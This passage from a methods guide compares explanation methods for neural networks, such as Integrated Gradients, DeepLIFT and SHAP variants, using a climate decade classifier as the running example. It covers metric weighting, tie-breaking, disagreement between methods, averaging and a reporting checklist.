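Bommer and colleagues propose that the user decide which properties are essential, compute skill scores for them, and pick a method by its scores or ranks. For example, if a network's parameters have a physical meaning, its explanations should change when the user randomises those parameters. A location test matters less if nobody can name the relevant region in advance. Bommer and colleagues compare the methods on a spider plot with one axis for each property.

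The guidelines of Gevaert and colleagues have four steps:

1. Choose a simple comparison, such as random numbers or an edge detector.
2. Select the metrics, by judgement or with a pilot study.
3. Test every method against the simple comparison.
4. Test the best methods against each other, and weigh the share of images each one wins against its cost.

The two approaches differ mainly in how the user selects metrics. Bommer and colleagues start from the purpose of the explanation, while the pilot study keeps metrics that rank the methods consistently and don't duplicate one another. But a consistent metric can still be irrelevant. Entropy, for example, might rank the methods the same way on every map even when the scientist has no use for concentrated maps. It seems better to choose the properties to measure by purpose and use a pilot only to choose among metrics for the same property.

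Bommer and colleagues rank methods by randomisation, while Gevaert and colleagues treat it as pass or fail, which fits the evidence better. Only Gevaert and colleagues use paired tests. Neither procedure includes a step for confirming results on new data or for giving all methods the same reference, although Bommer and colleagues did use the same reference for Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP.

### How weights decide a ranking

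A spider plot leaves readers to weigh the properties by eye. A composite score makes the weights explicit, but it can also make an arbitrary choice look objective. Here are invented skills for two methods, with composites under two sets of weights for faithfulness, robustness and randomisation, in that order:

| | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.80 |
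| Randomisation | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Composite with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.668 | 0.642 |
| Composite with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.716 | 0.726 |

The first composite for Integrated Gradients is 0.6 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.668. If the weight on robustness stays at 0.2, GradientSHAP ranks first once the weight on faithfulness falls below about 0.31.

Neither lead is reliable. If each skill has an independent standard error of 0.03, each composite has a standard error of 0.03 × √(0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.020. The difference between two composites then has a standard error of about 0.028, which is larger than both leads (0.026 and 0.010). A paired comparison, which computes the difference map by map, might reduce this error.

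GradientSHAP's lead under the randomisation-heavy weights is doubtful for another reason. If the user averages Integrated Gradients over the same background set, GradientSHAP's sampling error could produce this pattern. Sampling error lowers faithfulness and robustness, but it also makes maps less correlated after randomisation, so a large weight on randomisation would raise GradientSHAP's score when the user takes too few draws.

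If randomisation is used only as a pass-or-fail check, its weight is zero. Integrated Gradients leads on both remaining properties, so it ranks first whatever their weights. Converting the skills to ranks would not help, because a gap of 0.03 would count as much as one of 0.10. The user should fix the weights before scoring, publish the separate skills, and state the range of weights over which the top method stays first.

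### Breaking a tie

When two methods score about equally well, the usual tie-breaker is how much computation they need. In their ImageNet example, Gevaert and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for masked inputs) performed about as well as DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM but needed much more computation. They continued with only DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM, and suggested that a developer might choose Grad-CAM because it needs less computation. For a network as small as the decade classifier, this difference should rarely determine the choice.

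Repeatability is more useful for choosing a method. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give the same map on every run, apart from rounding. DeepSHAP does too if the user saves the background set. GradientSHAP also needs a saved random seed, which makes the map reproducible but doesn't reduce the sampling error.

The last tie-breaker is how easily the user can state the reference. Readers can quickly understand "relative to the average map of 1920–1949", whereas a background set needs a list of years, members and sampling rules. If a single reference suits the question, Integrated Gradients is preferable to GradientSHAP because it is more repeatable and its reference is easier to state. If the two methods give the same signs and similar totals for the regions of interest, the choice won't affect the conclusion, so the user should check this before spending long on a tie.

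### When each method is the better choice

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, all approximate the network around the input but differ in the neighbourhood they cover and how they measure error. It also proves a "no free lunch" theorem that no method is best in every neighbourhood. The choice of method therefore depends on the comparison the user wants to make.

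Integrated Gradients suits a question with one meaningful reference. It is also the natural choice for comparing retrained networks, because its attributions depend only on the function a network computes. Its published results on the decade classifier are at least as good as DeepSHAP's. The user has to take enough integration steps and accept that the maps on the straight line between the reference and the input may be physically unrealistic.

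DeepLIFT is the best option when the number of explanations is very large. Explaining all 6,440 maps for each of 50 networks takes about 322,000 backward passes with DeepLIFT and 64 million with 200-step Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, if the software supports it, is also useful when positive and negative evidence cancel inside a unit. DeepLIFT is safest on a shallow network that never multiplies units together.

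DeepSHAP suits comparisons between an input and many real maps. These comparisons are most useful for the middle decades, where a single average reference can leave important points without attribution. DeepSHAP needs logits rather than probabilities as the output, and its results on the convolutional decade classifier need extra checks because they were weak.

GradientSHAP can be used for the same kind of question in networks that do multiply units together, such as transformers. It can also draw from thousands of references without a separate pass for each one. There is some evidence in its favour from photographs. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) reports faithfulness correlations of 0.26 to 0.37 for GradientSHAP on three convolutional networks, against 0.22 to 0.31 for Integrated Gradients. The methods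 practically tied on two transformers. GradientSHAP has little to offer for the decade classifier, which is small enough to average Integrated Gradients over the background set directly and so avoid the sampling error.

### One map, several maps or an average

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a separate study, practitioners saw pairs of explanations for a network that predicts risk scores for criminal defendants, and were asked which explanation they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Showing two maps therefore helps little unless the user has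 a plan for interpreting their differences.

The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but 24 of the 25 thought the raw values of different methods were not comparable. Krishna and colleagues built measures from these answers. Sign agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that both explanations rank in their top k with the same sign. For the decade classifier, the user could compare the top ten of the 96 blocks. Two unrelated maps would share about one of their top ten blocks and agree on its sign half the time, so their sign agreement would be about 0.05.

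Some disagreement is expected. On tables of data about people, Krishna and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with input times gradient and disagreed with the plain gradient, as attribution and sensitivity should. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a protocol for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, with the same definition of a feature.
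2. Compare their references and the way they represent absent features.
3. Measure each method's numerical error against a run with more steps or samples.
4. Report a real disagreement only if these checks don't explain it.

They also state a stricter principle, that a disagreement is informative about the network only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a path and their other choices. Taken literally, this goes too far, because methods that shared every choice would hardly differ. With the same output and reference, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values agree whenever a network adds up separate effects of its inputs, so a difference between them shows that some inputs interact in the network.

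*GRANITE* (2026) takes a similar view. It traces disagreement to how methods fill in absent features and count interactions, and introduces a way to find regions of the input space where explanations agree. A climate scientist could likewise check whether two methods agree on maps from the 2060s but not on maps from the 2010s. *XALIGN* (2026) also argues for treating disagreement as a source of insight into the model instead of a weakness.

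Averaging the maps looks like a way to avoid choosing. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, prove that, for squared errors,

average error of the methods = error of the averaged map + spread of the methods around it.

The averaged map's squared error is therefore never higher than the mean of the methods' squared errors, but it can be higher than the best method's. Suppose the correct attribution for a region is 4, and two methods give 4.5 and 1. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 9, with a mean of 4.625. The averaged attribution is 2.75, and its squared error is about 1.56, much higher than the better method's 0.25.

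The experiments fit this pattern. On ImageNet photographs, Rieger and Hansen found that the average matched or beat every single method on five networks, but on small pictures of digits and clothing it was only comparable to the best methods. Decker and colleagues found that a plain average did not beat the best single method on Infidelity for any of their five networks. Fitting the weights to each image worked better, and the improvement carried over to some tests they had not optimised, including ROAD. But for most methods the fitted weights covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and different networks favoured different methods, so there is no fixed mixture that a climate scientist could reuse.

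Averaging also discards information the scientist may need. Rieger and Hansen scale each map to add up to 1 before averaging. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which averages attributions from different kinds of model, scales DeepLIFT's attributions to a length of 1. Both scalings discard the total that completeness guarantees. *Beyond single-model XAI* lists the shrinking of features with conflicting signs as an advantage of averaging. For the North Atlantic patch, this would be a drawback, because attributions of +1 and −1 average to 0, as if both methods had scored the patch as irrelevant.

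For the decade classifier, it seems better to use one method for the main map and show a second beside it, computed for the same output and reference. Blocks where the two methods give different signs should be marked. Higgs and colleagues note that converging evidence from several methods can reduce the biases of any one method, but this works only if the methods differ enough. Agreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on a shallow network follows largely from their formulas. Shapley values for the 96 blocks, estimated from random orders, would be a more independent check. Each order takes only about 96 evaluations of the network.

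Averaging one method over several references or retrained networks is less of a problem, because the result still has a clear meaning.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions, though they don't present it as an agreed standard. The table shows the checklist filled in for Integrated Gradients on the fully connected decade classifier, with suggested settings and invented scores.

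| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | Fully connected network, with 32 of the 40 CESM1 members used for training and validation; logit for the 2060s minus logit for the 1930s; one held-out map for 2068 |
| R2. Features and display | 13,680 grid points, added up into 96 blocks; signs kept; divided by the largest absolute value for display only |
| R3. Reference | Mean of the 960 maps for 1920–1949 from the same 32 members |
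| R4. Absent features | An absent temperature takes its reference value |
| R5. Path or sampling | Straight line, 200 steps, gradient taken at the middle of each step |
| R6. Guarantees | Completeness, up to numerical error; implementation invariance; not equal to Shapley values in general |
| R7. Numerical error and randomness | Completeness error of 0.5%; no random draws |
| R8. Randomisation check | Passed; correlation with the original map, signs kept, is 0.30 after randomising the weights |
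| R9. Faithfulness and robustness | Skills of 0.58 and 0.90 on held-out maps; blocks masked with reference values for the faithfulness test |
| R10. Known weaknesses | Neighbouring temperatures are correlated; maps along the line may be unrealistic; points equal to the reference get no attribution |

The reference should also appear in the caption of every attribution map, since readers often see a figure without the methods section. Higgs and colleagues also recommend reporting the reference with every attribution. For R6, the user should describe the method as they ran it. Sarpong and Commey list GradientSHAP as satisfying completeness in their table of properties, but a run with a limited number of draws satisfies it only on average.

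The checklist has no entry for how the user chose the method or whether the result holds after retraining, and both matter when data are scarce. The first entry should list every method and setting the user tried, the weights, and the result on new members, as in "We compared Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the same reference on 20 members, and Integrated Gradients did better on 16 of the other 20." The second could read: "We trained ten networks with different seeds, and at least nine gave the same sign in 71 of the 96 blocks."
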